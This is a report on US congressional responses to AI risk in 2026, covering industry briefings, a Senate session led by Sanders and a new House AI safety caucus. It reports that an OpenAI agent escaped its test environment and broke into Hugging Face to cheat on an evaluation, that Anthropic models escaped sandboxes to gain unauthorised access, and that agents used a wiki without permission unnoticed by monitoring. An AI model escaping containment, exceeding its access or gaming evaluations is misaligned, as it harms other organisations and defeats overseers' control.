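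The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings on cyberattacks, especially on essential services with little money for defence. Anthropic had held back the public release of its Mythos Preview model because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. At another briefing, on models whose safety rules people had bypassed, members saw how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quotes two Republicans. August Pfluger of Texas found it "very scary", and Andy Ogles of Tennessee said that Congress was "light years behind". These sessions dealt with serious misuse by people, and nothing in the public account suggests that they covered an AI system acting against its makers' wishes.

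That was much closer to the subject of a private briefing for senators of both parties that Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, called for 16 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported beforehand that it would address the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Sanders invited three speakers for an hour:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has become a prominent critic of the industry
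- Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute
- Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer

The planned topics included a pause in AI development. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, whereas at the Senate's 2023 forums senators had asked technology executives what rules they could accept. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* described the guests as people with "no direct stake" in how Congress writes the rules. They had no AI product to defend, but Tegmark's institute had been campaigning for a pause since 2023, and after the briefing he was asking for an "FDA for AI", modeled on the federal drug regulator. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports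 that Tegmark thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington. Sanders's session was the most direct of these sessions about catastrophic risk, but its guest list was among the least varied, and the senators would have needed another session to hear a well-informed case against a pause.

### A second caucus, for safety

On 19 November 2026, Representatives George Whitesides (D-California), Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) and Beyer launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They presented it as the first congressional caucus specifically about the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), names "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security". The AI Caucus's mission statement does not mention risk.

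The founders pointed to recent security incidents. In July an experimental OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, without any human telling it to. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. These cases helped the founders' argument because they were specific and the companies themselves had been testing the systems. Delaney had argued in 2017 that people would have many chances to step in before AI did serious harm. The Hugging Face breach did not disprove that, but it showed that a system could do something harmful before anyone stopped it.

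The founders were also worried about criminals using AI. In a summary published with the announcement, they wrote that AI tools had "drastically reduced the technical skills required for offensive cyber operations", with risks to infrastructure, personal data and banks. Smalley (2026) quoted the summary in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* and reported the founders' polling figures from the midterm elections. More than half of voters considered AI a major issue, and 43% trusted neither party to handle it.

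The caucus announced 26 founding members, including seven Republicans, three of them from Utah. Smalley found the number of Republicans notable because the White House firmly opposed regulating AI. The list leaves out the three co-chairs, two Democrats and one Republican, so the group began with 29 members, 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. That is almost as many as the AI Caucus had in February 2023, but with a clear Democratic majority. The AI Caucus has always divided its leadership equally between the parties.

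Whitesides argued that a separate body was needed because most other House groups either educate members or write legislation within their own party. He wanted the new caucus to be "a conduit" for bills on their way to the House floor, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. It would propose, comment on and endorse bills, and give a voice to members outside the committees that handle AI. Whitesides said Washington too often treated the choice as one between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether", and Moran said Congress could have both innovation and safety.

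His description fits the older group. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus still says that it brings experts together "to discuss the latest technologies" and the opportunities they create. But the new caucus follows the same rules. Neither group can pass a bill, and the rules would have allowed the AI Caucus to hold a briefing on the Hugging Face breach. The two differ mainly in purpose. A group that exists to endorse safety bills can ask its members to take sides, which would be awkward for one that promises to inform everybody.

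Beyer is a chair of both groups. He said at the launch that the risks were "real and growing" and that Congress could not wait for a major catastrophe. The AI Caucus's other leaders have made no known objection. Obernolte, Doris Matsui, Khanna and Lieu joined the new caucus as founding members. Obernolte may have joined without changing his mind since his remark about evil robots, because the new caucus also covers cyberattacks and promises to protect innovation. He had introduced his own bill for a federal AI framework in April. McCaul is the only AI Caucus chair missing from the list of founding members, and he had already announced in 2025 that he would not run for Congress again.

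Briefings are a large part of the plan. After a serious incident, the new caucus intends to call in "AI developers, technical experts, and government officials" to brief members and staff and to look for possible responses. Between incidents, it would keep offices up to date and put them in touch with outside experts. The incident briefings would differ from a general primer because staff would be asking about a particular failure soon after it happened.

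It would also mean hearing from the company whose system had failed. The developer usually has the best evidence, but it may not know everything or want to share what it knows. For example, two outside researchers found through internet searches that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki without permission for two months, and The Next Web reported that no monitoring system had caught it. Wheatley and Smalley both wrote that the caucus would invite "independent experts", but the founders' list includes only "technical experts", who could work for anyone. An investigator like Cotra would be a useful guest at the first of these briefings. In early December the caucus was about two weeks old and had no recorded events of its own.

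### Plans for January 2027

Democrats will take control of the House and Senate when the new Congress opens in January 2027, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Both AI caucuses will have to register again. Neither has published a list of chairs or events for 2027, though the new caucus has announced its goals. McCaul's departure will leave the AI Caucus with one Republican chair unless it appoints another. A Democratic House could make it easier to bring safety bills to a vote, although President Trump could still veto them.

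Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a body stronger than a caucus and has proposed a bipartisan joint committee on AI safety. Its model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. The new committee could have its own staff and hold hearings with sworn witnesses, so the public could read what AI companies told it.

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, said on X that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".
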